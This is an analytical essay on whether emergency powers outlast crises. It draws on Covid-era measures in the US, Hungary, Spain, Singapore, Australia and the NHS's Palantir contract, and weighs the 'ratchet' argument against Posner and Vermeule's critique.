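In the United States, the national emergency lasted from 13 March 2020 to 10 April 2023, and a separate public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023. These declarations mostly let the federal government waive rules and release money, while state governors ordered the closures. But the federal government used a 1944 health law to expel migrants at the border more than 2.5 million times, without hearing their asylum claims. Federal health officials tried to end the expulsions in the spring of 2022. Several states sued, a judge blocked the change, and the expulsions continued until May 2023.

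Some governments broke the law while they held emergency powers. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies during the pandemic. A stronger rule of law was also associated with a higher risk, which is surprising if the rule of law stops officials from exceeding their powers. Stricter rules are easier to break, but that probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the risk was also higher under constitutions with more permissive emergency provisions.

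Even a careful democracy can breach its own constitution in an emergency, as Spain did during the pandemic. In July 2021 its Constitutional Court held, by six votes to five, that the government had used the wrong type of emergency to confine people to their homes. In October it also ruled unconstitutional a six-month extension that Parliament had approved in a single vote. The emergency had ended in May, so the rulings served as a warning to future governments but came too late to lift the restrictions.

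### Why is American spending still higher?

As a share of the economy, federal spending rose from about 21% in 2019 to 31% in 2020, then fell to about 23% by 2025, reversing about four-fifths of the increase. CEI, a think tank that campaigns for smaller government, complains in *The missing guardrail in crisis politics* that spending remains at pandemic levels, with more than $7.45 trillion projected for 2026. That is true in dollars, but prices have risen by about a quarter since 2019 and the economy has grown.

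In January 2020, the Congressional Budget Office had already forecast that spending would reach about 23% of the economy by 2030. Spending is above the path it forecast, but probably by only about a percentage point.

Nearly all the big crisis programmes have ended. The government stopped making emergency loans to small businesses and paying extra unemployment benefits in 2021. A larger tax credit for parents lasted one year, although President Biden wanted to keep it. More generous health insurance subsidies lasted longest. Congress introduced them in 2021, extended them once, and let them lapse at the end of 2025.

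Annual federal spending rose by about $2.6 trillion between 2019 and 2025. Interest, Social Security pensions and the health programmes Medicare and Medicaid account for about two-thirds of that. Pensions and health care grew mainly because the population aged and prices rose. Part of the rise in interest comes from pandemic borrowing. Congress approved about $5 trillion of relief, which would add about $165 billion a year in interest if the government borrowed all of it at 3.3%. Total interest costs rose by about $600 billion, so most of the increase comes from higher interest rates and other borrowing.

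This leaves some lasting cost from the crisis, but hardly any lasting authority.

### What happened to the contact-tracing data?

Singapore's government said its TraceTogether app would be used only to trace infections. In January 2021 a minister admitted that the police could obtain the data under ordinary criminal procedure, and they had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, Parliament confirmed that the police could obtain the data but limited their access to seven categories of serious crime. The government shut the system down in February 2023 and deleted the data, except the records from the murder case.

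Early in the pandemic, in May 2020, Australia's Parliament made it a crime to use data from the COVIDSafe app for almost anything except contact tracing. It also required the government to delete the data once the app was no longer needed, which the government did in August 2022. Deletion was probably easy to accept because the app, which cost about A$21 million, had found only two infected people whom human tracers had missed.

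In many European countries, contact-tracing apps kept their records on people's own phones rather than in a central store, and erased them after about two weeks. A government that changed its mind about deleting the data therefore had little to keep. Other pandemic data systems lasted, including a platform that England's National Health Service later expanded.

### Hungary's six years of decrees

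Hungary's government declared a "state of danger", an emergency in which ministers can override acts of Parliament by decree, on 11 March 2020. The government lifted it that June, brought it back in November, and kept it after most health restrictions had gone. In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of danger. The government declared one the same day and ended the Covid emergency a week later, so its emergency powers continued without a break. Mészáros (2024), in *How Misuse of Emergency Powers Dismantled the Rule of Law in Hungary*, argues that this let ministers keep pandemic measures in place and use them to deal with the war.

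From November 2022 the government needed Parliament's permission for each extension of up to 180 days, but the number of extensions was unlimited, and the governing parties held two-thirds of the seats. In *Government by Decree*, Horváth (2026) found that Parliament justified its last three renewals in almost identical words.

Horváth counted 1,081 decrees that the government issued under its emergency powers between March 2020 and the end of 2024, of which 455 overrode acts of Parliament. More than a hundred had no discernible connection with either the pandemic or the war. Ministers overrode the electricity law most often.

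Hungary's government used the power less as each crisis faded. Emergency decrees made up more than half of all government decrees in the first wave of the pandemic, but less than a fifth in the last nine months of 2024. The government still had the power, however, and in February 2026 it issued a decree dismissing lawsuits that at least four municipalities, including Budapest, had brought over a tax, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Blocking Lawsuits Undermines Rule of Law* (2026). Opposition parties or independents led all of these municipalities. The Constitutional Court did not annul the part of the decree that bound the courts until 6 May, according to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026), by which time Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had lost an election.

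Parliament's last extension had kept the emergency in force through that election. In Telex's *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025), the co-chair of a Hungarian human rights group warned that ministers could use the emergency to change the election rules, but didn't expect drastic steps.

Even Péter Magyar, who had won the election, didn't want the emergency to end at once. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) reports that he asked the outgoing government to extend it to 31 May, because at least 160 decrees would otherwise become invalid overnight. The government refused, so the new parliament voted at its first sitting, on 9 May, to turn many of the decrees into law. The vote was 190 to six, according to XpatLoop's *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026). The emergency expired a few days later. Hungary thus dealt in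 one sitting with a difficulty that Israel also has, since many Israeli laws depend on an emergency.

The new law kept some price caps and a pause on loan repayments for struggling farmers. It let other measures lapse, including a simpler way of reporting local business tax. Deloitte's *Emergency decrees* notes that the law sets no general end date, so some of these rules may become permanent.

Hungary's rollback is still more substantial than France's after its terrorism emergency, because the rules Hungary kept are mostly economic and its ministers lost the power to override Parliament. A later government could probably regain that power, though. eucrim's *Hungary* (2026) records criticism from February that recent amendments had left the government's broad emergency mandate intact. Magyar's government has also extended a separate migration emergency, which dates from 2016, to the end of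 2026, although Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) argues that nothing now justifies it.

### The American states that cut emergency powers

Some American states ended up with less executive authority than they started with, which in the earlier example would mean an index that starts at 10, peaks at 40 and ends below 10. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, counts fifteen states whose legislatures reduced their governors' emergency powers. In a sixteenth, Michigan, the state's supreme court struck down a 1945 emergency law. About 43% of Americans live in these states.

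Many of the new laws limit how long an emergency can last without the legislature's consent. The limit is 21 days in Montana and Pennsylvania and 30 in Kentucky. Others ban particular kinds of orders. For example, fourteen states barred governors from changing gun rules in an emergency, though no governor had tried to.

Health officials lost powers too. *The Lockdown Showdown*, from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cites a count of at least 26 states that had passed laws limiting public health orders by September 2021. Some of these laws also barred private businesses from requiring masks or vaccines, which gave the state more control over businesses.

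Pennsylvania's legislature had the same difficulty as Congress in taking powers back. In June 2020 it voted to end the governor's Covid emergency, but the state's supreme court held that the governor could veto the resolution, so legislators needed two-thirds of both chambers to override him. They then proposed a constitutional amendment, which in Pennsylvania goes to the voters without the governor's approval. Voters approved it in May 2021 by about 52% to 48%, and the legislature then ended the emergency.

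Kentucky hardly has a retrieval problem, because a simple majority of each chamber's members can override a veto there. Only six states have such a rule, and four of them (Arkansas, Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee) are among Schwab's fifteen states, compared with 11 of the other 44. We would expect this if the retrieval problem matters, but the veto rule may not be the reason, because all four have Republican legislatures and Republicans led most of the campaign against emergency powers.

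Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, thinks that most of the new limits will damage the response to the next emergency. He distinguishes "principled constraints", which make governors answer for their decisions, from "structural disablements", which stop them from acting. He counts automatic end dates, legislative vetoes and blanket bans on certain orders as disablements. If tornadoes hit Kentucky and a dam bursts, the governor's declaration lapses after 30 days unless the legislature extends it, but most state legislatures are part-time, and members may be unable or unwilling to meet. Federal disaster aid in practice depends on an active state declaration, so a lapse could stall that aid too. Schwab would prefer rules that call the legislature into session automatically, let it change particular orders through ordinary legislation, and put very long emergencies to the voters.

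Schwab accepts that many of the legislators' complaints were reasonable. States had written their emergency laws for floods and hurricanes, but governors used them for months or years. According to Reason, 46 of Kentucky's 57 earlier declarations were for storms. Pennsylvania's governor renewed a 90-day declaration four times in 11 months, and in November 2020 gave restaurants and bars two days' notice to close on the night before Thanksgiving. By then, eight months into the pandemic, legislators had had time to meet and vote on whether restaurants should open. The dispute wasn't purely partisan, since Republican legislators in Idaho and Democratic legislators in New York restrained governors of their own party.

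Reason also argues that states with stricter policies didn't clearly have fewer deaths. That is weak evidence, because it compares raw death rates without adjusting for the age of each state's population or when the virus arrived.

Schwab's evidence on the effects of the new limits is also thin. The disasters he discusses are hypothetical, and he leaves later research to test whether the limits have weakened any real response. Legislatures can sometimes act in time. By October 2021, Connecticut's legislature had voted six times to extend its governor's pandemic powers. Kentucky's extended the state's Covid emergency that September, in a special session that the governor had to call. But Connecticut's governor and legislative majority belonged to the same party. The risk that a legislature won't act in time is greatest where the two belong to different parties and the legislature can't call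 itself into session.

Time limits on emergency powers seem easier to defend than bans. A legislature can extend a declaration with one vote, but if it has banned a type of order that turns out to be necessary, it has to change the law in the middle of a crisis.

### Which powers came back?

Lockdowns were unusually easy to roll back. Closing businesses reduces a government's tax revenue, requires relief spending and loses votes, and nearly everyone bears the burden, as with Britain's wartime identity cards. Governments had good reasons to end lockdowns even when no law required it. We should expect governments to be less likely to give up powers that do them little harm and affect few voters. The American border expulsions fell on people who couldn't vote, and they outlasted almost every domestic restriction. Hungary's ministers kept the power to override Parliament for years after most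 health restrictions had ended, because it made governing easier.

Governments were more likely to lift restrictions than to lose the authority to impose them again. England kept its lockdown law, and Hungary's constitution still provides for a state of danger, but France's Parliament and many American state legislatures removed or narrowed such powers. The American legislatures went furthest. They acted largely because the pandemic had shown people how much a governor could do under laws that had drawn little notice for decades.

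## Is the ratchet argument sound?

The ratchet argument is sound for some powers but fails as a general rule about emergencies. After Covid, several American states left their governors with less power than before, which shouldn't happen if emergency powers only ever grow. The best-known attack on the argument comes from Posner and Vermeule (2007), who argued in *Terror in the Balance* that judges should give the government wide latitude in emergencies. They therefore had to answer critics who fear that the government will keep whatever power it gains. If the critics are right, the harm done by an emergency measure includes the harm it does in every later year it stays in force.

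### Why would a power rise but not fall?

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule complained that ratchet theorists don't explain what lets powers grow but stops them shrinking. Rival parties, two chambers and a crowded timetable make a law hard to repeal, but they should have made it just as hard to pass. They also doubted that rational people would agree to a temporary power if they could see it would become permanent.

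A president who did not veto a grant of power can still veto its repeal, and people who have come to depend on a programme can block its repeal by lobbying. The law professor Mark Tushnet suggested another possibility in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004). A crisis can give people new information about a policy's drawbacks and benefits, or it can loosen the political limits on officials who already wanted the policy.

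If those limits tighten again later, they will make the new power harder to repeal. Suppose a legislature has 100 members and needs 60 votes to change the law. Before an attack, 45 members favour a surveillance power. Just afterwards 75 do, so it passes. Ten years later support is back to 45, but the 55 opponents are five votes short of repeal. The power remains in force without majority support, even though passing it and repealing it require the same number of votes.

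Some evidence suggests that this happened in 2001. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, reports that opponents of the PATRIOT Act recognised many of the proposals as ones Congress had refused before the attacks. He also points out that honest officials in a hurry would reuse old drafts too.

Legislators can see the danger coming, as Posner and Vermeule expected. House Republicans put end dates on some provisions of the PATRIOT Act, and President Bush's negotiator objected strongly. When Tom Daschle, who led the Senate, asked whether Bush would veto the bill over the end dates, the negotiator had to say no. But Congress made most of those provisions permanent in 2006, so foresight helped less than one might hope.

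### The libertarian ratchet

The 60-vote rule can protect liberties too. If a spying scandal persuades 75 members to ban a kind of surveillance, the ban will survive even after 55 of them want to lift it. Posner and Vermeule call this version the libertarian ratchet, in which protections accumulate from one emergency to the next. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 looks like an example, since Congress passed it after learning that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans. The limits on governors after Covid look like another.

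*Executive Action*, the Washington Examiner's review of the book, suggests that Posner and Vermeule think a libertarian ratchet is closer to what really happens, with guilt after each emergency leading to unsustainable grants of liberty. But in their earlier article they criticised that ratchet too, and said that even if rights have grown over time, a ratchet isn't the reason. The ratchet idea is probably most useful as a warning. Laws that are hard to repeal can protect liberty as easily as they can entrench government power, so they aren't enough reason to expect government power to grow.

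They also object that if every emergency had reduced liberty and nothing had restored it, Americans should have very little left. Congress made some criticism of the government a crime in 1798 and again in 1918, yet Americans can criticise it much more freely now than they could under either law.

This refutes the claim that all powers accumulate, but not the narrower claim that some do, because surveillance can expand while speech becomes freer. Ni Aolain, in *Terror Conflated?*, also objects that the book considers only six periods of American history. She argues that research on other countries consistently finds that emergency powers are rarely short-lived. One of her examples is the Defence of the Realm Act of 1914, which Britain exported to its colonies and which helped shape modern cabinet government.

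Her complaint about the narrow sample is fair, and Israel's record supports it. But "rarely" is too strong, because nearly every government lifted its pandemic lockdowns. Her review also mostly cites evidence from other books, including her own, so it can't show how often powers persist.

American courts have often followed a cycle rather than a ratchet, deferring to the executive early in a crisis and challenging it later. Within five years of the 2001 attacks, they had begun to strike down the Bush administration's detention practices. Two Supreme Court opinions by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had given them a way to do this. The first, in 1921, upheld emergency rent control in Washington, and the second, in 1924, held that such a law can lapse when the emergency ends. Vermeule's *Holmes on Emergencies* calls this "ex post sunsetting", because the court in effect adds an end date afterwards.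 This works only if judges are willing to declare an emergency over, which the British judges in Harry Willcock's case were not.

### Do people come to like emergency powers?

Some versions of the ratchet argument assume that people get used to new powers, so that searches which shocked them in the first year seem normal by the tenth. Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to assume this, and neither did Abraham Lincoln. When he defended military arrests during the Civil War, he was answering people who feared that Americans would lose their liberties for good. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's review, he replied that he could no more believe this than that a sick man would grow so fond of emetics (drugs that cause vomiting) that he kept taking them once he was well.

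Britain's identity cards and the Covid lockdowns support Lincoln's argument, since people got tired of both. But people encountered those measures every day, and a power that most people never encounter can last even if nobody likes it.

Emergency powers may also last because officials get used to them. Ni Aolain argues that lessons pass between the exceptional legal system and the ordinary one, which makes the emergency hard to undo. France's security laws fit this description well. By 2017 the police and ministries had used their emergency powers for two years and could tell Parliament which ones they wanted to keep.

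Posner and Vermeule also argue that people may already have adapted to a bad arrangement before the crisis, and that the crisis can free them from it. In the Second World War, the American government encouraged women to take jobs in essential industries, which had large effects on relations between the sexes after the war. If habit is a reason to doubt people's approval of the new arrangement, it is also a reason to doubt their attachment to the old one.

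### What if the leftovers are good?

Even if some emergency powers persist, that may be a good thing. In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) credit the Civil War with the end of slavery, the Depression with Social Security and labour regulation, and the First World War with votes for American women. Higgs, who counts Social Security as part of the ratchet, largely agrees with them about what happened but disagrees about whether it was good.

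Posner and Vermeule's examples show that a crisis can leave good things behind, but not that it tends to. They also give two reasons to think it does. People pay more attention to public affairs in an emergency, and leaders who need the whole population to fight or pay taxes have to offer something in return, such as the vote. Tushnet is more suspicious and thinks politicians may exploit people's biases to get what they already wanted. Posner and Vermeule reply that politicians use tricks in calm times too.

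The point about bargaining is convincing for the world wars, when governments needed nearly everyone's cooperation. It applies much less to a terrorism law that burdens a small minority, because the government needs nothing from that minority that it would have to make concessions to get.

How an emergency measure lasted also matters. Lincoln freed slaves in the rebel states by a war measure in 1863, but to abolish slavery by constitutional amendment in 1865, supporters of abolition had to win a new and harder vote in Congress and the states. That is different from a power that survives because its opponents are five votes short of ending it.

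David Cole, another law professor, described the book's approach as radical scepticism in his 2008 review, *No Reason to Believe*. The label fits much of the argument, which is often that we have no reason to expect emergency policies to be worse than others. But if we can't tell, we also have no reason to assume that a policy that outlasts the crisis is good, which seems to favour reviewing it afterwards.

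### Learning or ratchet?

In a 2008 article, Vermeule offers a useful way to distinguish a ratchet from a sensible change of mind. He imagines a rational legislature that revises its estimate of a threat as evidence comes in and delegates power accordingly. It would give the executive more power after an attack, and it should also take that power back if the estimate falls.

Suppose, with invented figures, that legislators see a 10% chance that a terrorist network is operating in their country. If there is one, the chance of an attack in any year is 40%, and otherwise it is 2%. After an attack, the chance that a network exists rises to

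(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 69%.

Each quiet year then lowers the chance, to 58%, 45%, 34% and 24%. If the legislators think that long detention without charge is justified only while the chance is above 30%, they should allow it after the attack and end it after the fourth quiet year. If they still allow it after ten quiet years, that looks like a ratchet.

But sometimes a rational legislature would keep a power indefinitely. Security procedures before the 2001 attacks were based on the assumption that hijackers would not be willing to die and able to fly the plane. The attacks showed that they might be, and that remains true however many years pass without another attack.

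A harder problem is that the years may be quiet *because* of the power, in which case legislators can infer much less from them about whether the threat has gone. Supporters of almost any security measure can make this argument, so we need separate evidence on whether the measure works. Such evidence sometimes exists, and it gave little support for the phone-records programme that replaced bulk collection.

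Vermeule asks whether legislatures grant too much power in the first place. He examines the PATRIOT Act, the authorisation of force that Congress passed three days after the 2001 attacks, and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, which followed the London bombings of July 2005. In each case the executive got more power, but much less than it had asked for.

The White House wanted authority to use force against any future terrorism or aggression, and to spend whatever the president thought necessary. Congress refused both within days. The attorney general wanted to detain foreigners indefinitely without court review, but got seven days, with review. Prime Minister Tony Blair wanted to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, and Parliament allowed 28.

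Part of Vermeule's explanation comes from bargaining theory. Everyone is in a hurry after an attack, but what matters is who is in the greater hurry. In the standard model, two sides take turns to propose how to divide a gain, and each values a deal in the next round at a fraction δ of the same deal now. The side that proposes first gets

(1 − δ<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − δ<sub>1</sub>δ<sub>2</sub>),

where δ<sub>1</sub> is its own patience and δ<sub>2</sub> is the other side's. If the president proposes first and both figures are 0.99, he gets about half. If a crisis cuts his patience to 0.8 and Congress's to 0.9, his share falls to 36%, even though Congress is also more desperate than before.

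Fear doesn't affect everyone the same way either. Vermeule cites an experiment in which reminding people of their own deaths increased support for the PATRIOT Act among conservatives but not among liberals. Some people respond to an attack by becoming more afraid of the government.

All this makes it harder to dismiss emergency laws as the product of panic, but it doesn't show that legislators were reassessing the threat rationally. David Winnick, the Labour MP who proposed the 28-day limit, said he had simply doubled the existing 14 days, and a colleague asked whether he thought the threat was only twice as bad as before.

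Comparing the laws passed with what the executive requested can also understate what it gained, because officials may later read a law more broadly than legislators did. Jim Sensenbrenner, one of the PATRIOT Act's authors, said in 2013 that the collection of phone records was an abuse of the act. Presidents also relied on the 2001 authorisation of force to fight groups such as Islamic State.

More importantly for the ratchet argument, the article covers little of what happened after the laws passed. A legislature could grant the right power in a crisis and still be unable to withdraw it years later. Britain did withdraw the 28-day limit in 2011, as a legislature that learns from experience might, though it took a change of government.

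### What a sound claim needs

These arguments leave room for a ratchet claim if it contains four things:

- A named power, such as holding suspects without charge for 28 days. "Executive power" is too broad, because some parts of it grow while others shrink.
- A baseline for how much of the power would exist anyway.
- A mechanism that blocks reversal but did not block the grant. An obstacle that normally blocks both will do, if the crisis removed it for a while.
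- A reason to think that keeping the power does harm, since otherwise we may be looking at a lesson learned.

The trend before a crisis isn't a sufficient baseline, because earlier emergencies may have steepened it. Higgs complains in *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that economists sometimes dismiss emergencies as outliers or temporary deviations from the trend.

The PATRIOT Act is probably the most familiar modern example of a supposed ratchet. Austen Givens's *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2013) lists six reasons why laws like it are hard to scale back. Givens doesn't claim to prove that the Act is a ratchet, but the list covers most of the explanations people give.

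| Why the law might survive | What this would explain |
|---|---|
| It works | Learning, since legislators would keep it on reflection |
| It helps against other threats too | Learning, if those threats justify the power |
| Repealing any law is difficult | A ratchet, if the crisis made the law unusually easy to pass |
| Politicians fear blame if an attack follows repeal | A ratchet, because the same fear helped the law pass |
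| People trust the government more in a crisis | Why the law passed, but not why it lasts after trust fades |
| People get used to a higher level of security | A ratchet, if they really do |

Fear of blame is the best answer to Posner and Vermeule's demand for a mechanism behind the ratchet. It makes legislators more willing to grant a power and less willing to repeal it, which explains why the same fear that blocks repeal didn't block the grant. But it doesn't always keep a power in place, since Congress let three surveillance provisions expire in 2020.

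The claim about the whole Act fails because the Act's 342 pages contain many separate powers, which had different fates. Givens wrote in 2013 that every attempt to modify or repeal parts of the Act had failed, but Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015.

The FBI's national security letters are a better example. They existed before 2001, but the Act made them easier to issue and set no end date for the change. The FBI issued about 8,000 in 2000 and 56,000 in 2004. An existing trend could explain that increase only if the number had already been growing by 63% a year, so the Act and the crisis were probably responsible for most of it. There was also evidence of harm, as the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2007 that the FBI had misused the letters and under-reported their number to Congress.

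The FBI's national security letters are a specific power for which we have a rough baseline, a plausible ratchet mechanism and some evidence of harm. But 2004 was only three years after the September 11 attacks, when a rational legislature might have wanted the FBI to use the letters heavily. To show that the FBI's *use* of them ratcheted up, we would need figures from calmer years and a rough idea of how many letters helped to solve a case.

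## Who works to keep a crisis programme once the crisis is over?

The officials who run a crisis programme, the firms that supply it and the people who benefit from it can become its defenders. They may not have been an organised group before the crisis, so they couldn't have blocked or passed anything then, but they can resist repeal later. This makes them a plausible cause of a ratchet, though they don't always succeed. American war production boards closed within months of the end of each world war. By contrast, England's National Health Service (NHS) first hired a software company for £1 in March 2020 and is due to keep using its software until 2029.

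### Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs

Suppose a programme set up in a crisis pays 1,000 firms $100,000 a year each. It costs $100 million a year, shared equally by 100 million taxpayers. If the government proposes to end it, each firm stands to lose $100,000 a year and has good reason to hire a lobbyist. Each taxpayer stands to gain a dollar a year and has little reason to do anything. If every firm puts 2% of its annual payment into a joint campaign, the campaign has $2 million. Opponents could match that only if two million taxpayers each gave the whole dollar they would save in a year.

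The firms would fight to keep the programme even if it wasted money. If each firm spends $70,000 of its payment on the required work, it gains $30,000, and together the firms gain $30 million. The country may be getting very little for its $100 million, but a firm with $30,000 at stake will outspend a taxpayer who stands to lose a dollar.

The economist Mancur Olson, who set out this logic in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), saw that each firm would also prefer the others to pay for the campaign, since it keeps its $100,000 whether or not it contributes. A thousand firms may therefore lobby less than their combined stake would suggest. A single contractor that receives the whole $100 million has no other firms to leave the campaign to.

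Officials who run the programme don't receive its payments, but their jobs and reputations may depend on it, and they usually know more about it than anyone who wants to close it. This argument is incomplete, because more than a few programmes with organised beneficiaries do end.

### Do government agencies die?

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman listed 175 organisations that existed within American federal departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85%, were still there in 1973. About one in 300 disappeared each year, while businesses failed roughly twice as often.

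But Kaufman compared two snapshots, so he missed the agencies that matter most here, those that came and went with a crisis between the two dates. The War Production Board, for example, lasted only from 1942 to 1945. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, David Lewis (2002) instead followed federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 62% of them no longer existed by the end of that period. Agencies were most at risk when their political opponents came to power.

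Later studies also link closures to politics. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that federal domestic programmes were more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted since they were created. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky, Moseley and colleagues, 2016) found that British agencies were at greater risk of closure after a change of government or minister, but that missing their performance targets made no clear difference. Agencies seem to close when new people take charge, which may be long after the emergency is over.

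Closing an agency isn't always a rollback, either. Nixon's Federal Energy Office closed within a year, but only because a larger agency replaced it.

### Why did the war boards close so quickly?

The War Industries Board, which directed American production in the First World War, closed on 1 January 1919, seven weeks after the armistice. The War Production Board closed in November 1945, two months after Japan's formal surrender, and left a smaller body to run the remaining controls. Many of the people who ran these boards were businessmen on leave who had careers to go back to. Some still drew their company salaries and took a dollar a year from the government. The firms under the boards' control wanted to sell cars and refrigerators to civilians again. They would have borne much of the burden of continued controls, and they were well organised and had lobbyists.

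Some wartime measures had no such opponents. Mises Wire's *The “Ratchet Effect”* points out that rationing ended after the war, but employers kept withholding income tax from wages. Withholding gets the Treasury its money sooner, and workers notice a tax less if they never receive the money.

New York's rent controls, which Higgs uses as an example of a wartime legacy, fit the simple model less well. The federal government froze the city's rents at their March 1943 levels, and New York State took over the controls in 1950. The oldest controls still covered about 24,000 apartments in 2023, and a system dating from 1969 covered nearly a million. The controls have lasted even though landlords are the smaller and better-organised group and so, on Olson's logic, should have won. About two-thirds of the city's households rent, and a tenant who might lose a cheap apartment has thousands of dollars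 a year at stake. Apart from landlords, the people who lose most are probably those still looking for an apartment, who are hard to organise.

To keep the controls, the city has to find every three years that a housing emergency continues, which it can do while fewer than 5% of rental homes are vacant. Many economists think rent control reduces the supply of rental housing and, if so, the controls help to prolong the emergency that justifies them.

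The American telephone tax is a weaker example of a lasting crisis measure than its reputation as a war tax that survived for more than a century suggests. Congress introduced it in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War, as one cent on long-distance calls that cost more than 15 cents. Congress dropped it in 1902, 1916 and 1924, but brought it back each time the government needed money, and it has been in force continuously only since 1932. In 2006, after losing in several appeals courts, the Treasury stopped collecting it on long-distance calls but kept a 3% tax on local service. No industry depended on the tax. It lasted because it raised money and cost each caller too little to be worth fighting.

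### From a £1 contract to a national platform

The NHS's Covid-19 data store shows how a contractor, officials and users can all gain reasons to keep a crisis system. In March 2020 the NHS needed to know which hospitals were running out of beds and ventilators. It gathered the data in one store and used Foundry, software from the American company Palantir, to combine and display it. In *The power of data in a pandemic* (2020), a government blog post, officials promised to use the data only for Covid-19, close the store once they had contained the outbreak, and have the data destroyed or returned.

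Palantir's work for the NHS grew as follows.

| Period | Arrangement | Value | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to June 2020 | Emergency contract | £1 | Almost nothing |
| June to December 2020 | Extension | About £1.5m | £0.25m |
| December 2020 to December 2022 | Two-year contract with no published tender | £23.5m | £1.0m |
| December 2022 to June 2023 | Extension | £11.5m | £1.9m |
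| June 2023 to June 2024 | "Transition and exit" contract with no open tender | £24.9m | £2.1m |
| March 2024 to March 2031 at the latest | Federated Data Platform, after a competitive tender | £182m, forecast to reach £330m | £2.2m to £3.9m |

The monthly figures show how much more Palantir had to lose by 2023 than in 2020. They cover different amounts of work, so they aren't evidence that the company raised its prices.

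Palantir's relationship with the NHS began before the pandemic. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Data giant given ‘emergency’ Covid contract had been wooing NHS for months* (2021) reported that Palantir's British head, Louis Mosley, had hosted a dinner in July 2019 for the chair of NHS England, which runs the service. That October, senior NHS figures were discussing a single national patient record. So the NHS might well have bought a data platform without a pandemic, and the crisis may mainly have affected who supplied it.

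Mosley later told MPs that the £1 deal was in effect a three-month trial, and that many industries let customers try before they buy. The committee's chair replied that small companies can't afford to give their services away, according to the transcript of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of government* (2025).

Campaigners sued over Palantir's two-year contract, and in March 2021 the government agreed not to extend it beyond Covid-19 without consulting the public (Digital Health News' *Palantir’s contract ‘won’t be extended without public consultation’* (2021)). According to NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store*, the notices that had compelled hospitals and family doctors to share confidential patient information expired as scheduled on 30 June 2022. But hospitals and family doctors could still lawfully share it for Covid-19 purposes, and NHS England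 continued to receive it.

By the end of 2022 NHS England had still not chosen a long-term supplier. Its *Contract Extension of the Data Platform Services* (2023) justified keeping Palantir for six more months by saying that a change would cause "significant inconvenience" and duplicate costs. British procurement rules then accepted almost exactly these difficulties as grounds for a public body to extend a contract without a new tender, provided the extra cost was no more than half the original value.

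The next contract, in June 2023, was supposed to move pandemic products to whoever won the tender for the permanent platform. It described those products as supporting both the Covid-19 response and the recovery of planned operations (NHS England, 2023). Palantir won the tender five months later, so the products stayed with Palantir.

NHS England's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2023) records seven tenders, and Digital Health News' *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023) reports that the losers included Oracle and IBM. But rivals had told the trade journal HSJ that the transition contract gave Palantir an unfair advantage. Palantir had also spent three years learning how NHS data worked. That experience may have improved its bid, which is a good reason to choose it, but other companies had no equal chance to gain it.

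The new platform differs from the old store in more than name. Hospitals use it for work such as scheduling operations, and each hospital trust controls its own version. Palantir may not sell the data or train its own AI models on it. The crisis left the NHS with a supplier and its software more than with any power over patients. Still, officials had promised to close the data store, and some of what they built for it became part of a permanent system. The NHS made its promise in a blog post, whereas Australia deleted the data from its COVIDSafe app under an act of Parliament.

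### Why ministers kept Palantir in 2026

The first three years of Palantir's NHS contract end in March 2027, and the government had to decide by December 2026 whether to continue (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). In June a committee of MPs urged ministers to end the contract at that point and use an in-house system or a British supplier (Foxglove, *UK Govt must listen to MPs' call for end to Palantir contract*). Ministers decided against it, and on 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir would stay until 2029 and that an 18-month search for the next supplier would start in the second half of 2027. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" but did not say whether Palantir could bid again (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*).

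Supporters say the platform helps hospitals treat more patients, and Mosley warned that ending the contract would harm care. Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* says NHS England reported that hospitals using the platform carried out more procedures, but later conceded that it couldn't tell whether the platform was the cause. By June 2026, 168 trusts had signed up (Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS: Palantir*, 2026), yet Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) reports that officials counted dozens of hospitals as benefiting when they were not using it.

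Opponents object to Palantir's work for the Israeli military and for American immigration enforcement, and some patients seem to share their distrust. Over four months in 2026, about 60,000 more people opted out of sharing their data, and Frith linked the increase to mistrust of the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*).

Officials who introduced the system have defended it too. Ming Tang, who helped lead the data store team in 2020 and became NHS England's chief data officer, said publicly that the platform was delivering. In a parliamentary debate published as Westminster Brief's *NHS Federated Data Platform*, an MP replied that someone who had brought Palantir in "would say that". That is a fair objection, but Tang also knew the system better than most of its critics. Anyone deciding whether to close a programme will face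 this difficulty, because the people who know it best usually helped to build it.

Ministers kept Palantir mainly because they concluded that removing it would be "too disruptive", since they would have had about four months to replace it (Marsden, 2026, *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*). Foxglove, the group that had sued in 2021, called this nonsense, because the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support if the NHS leaves. Foxglove is right that leaving needn't mean switching the system off in March. But Palantir would probably have kept running much of the platform during that period, so the two options differed less in practice than either side implied, and the main difference is that an exit would have committed the NHS to leaving.

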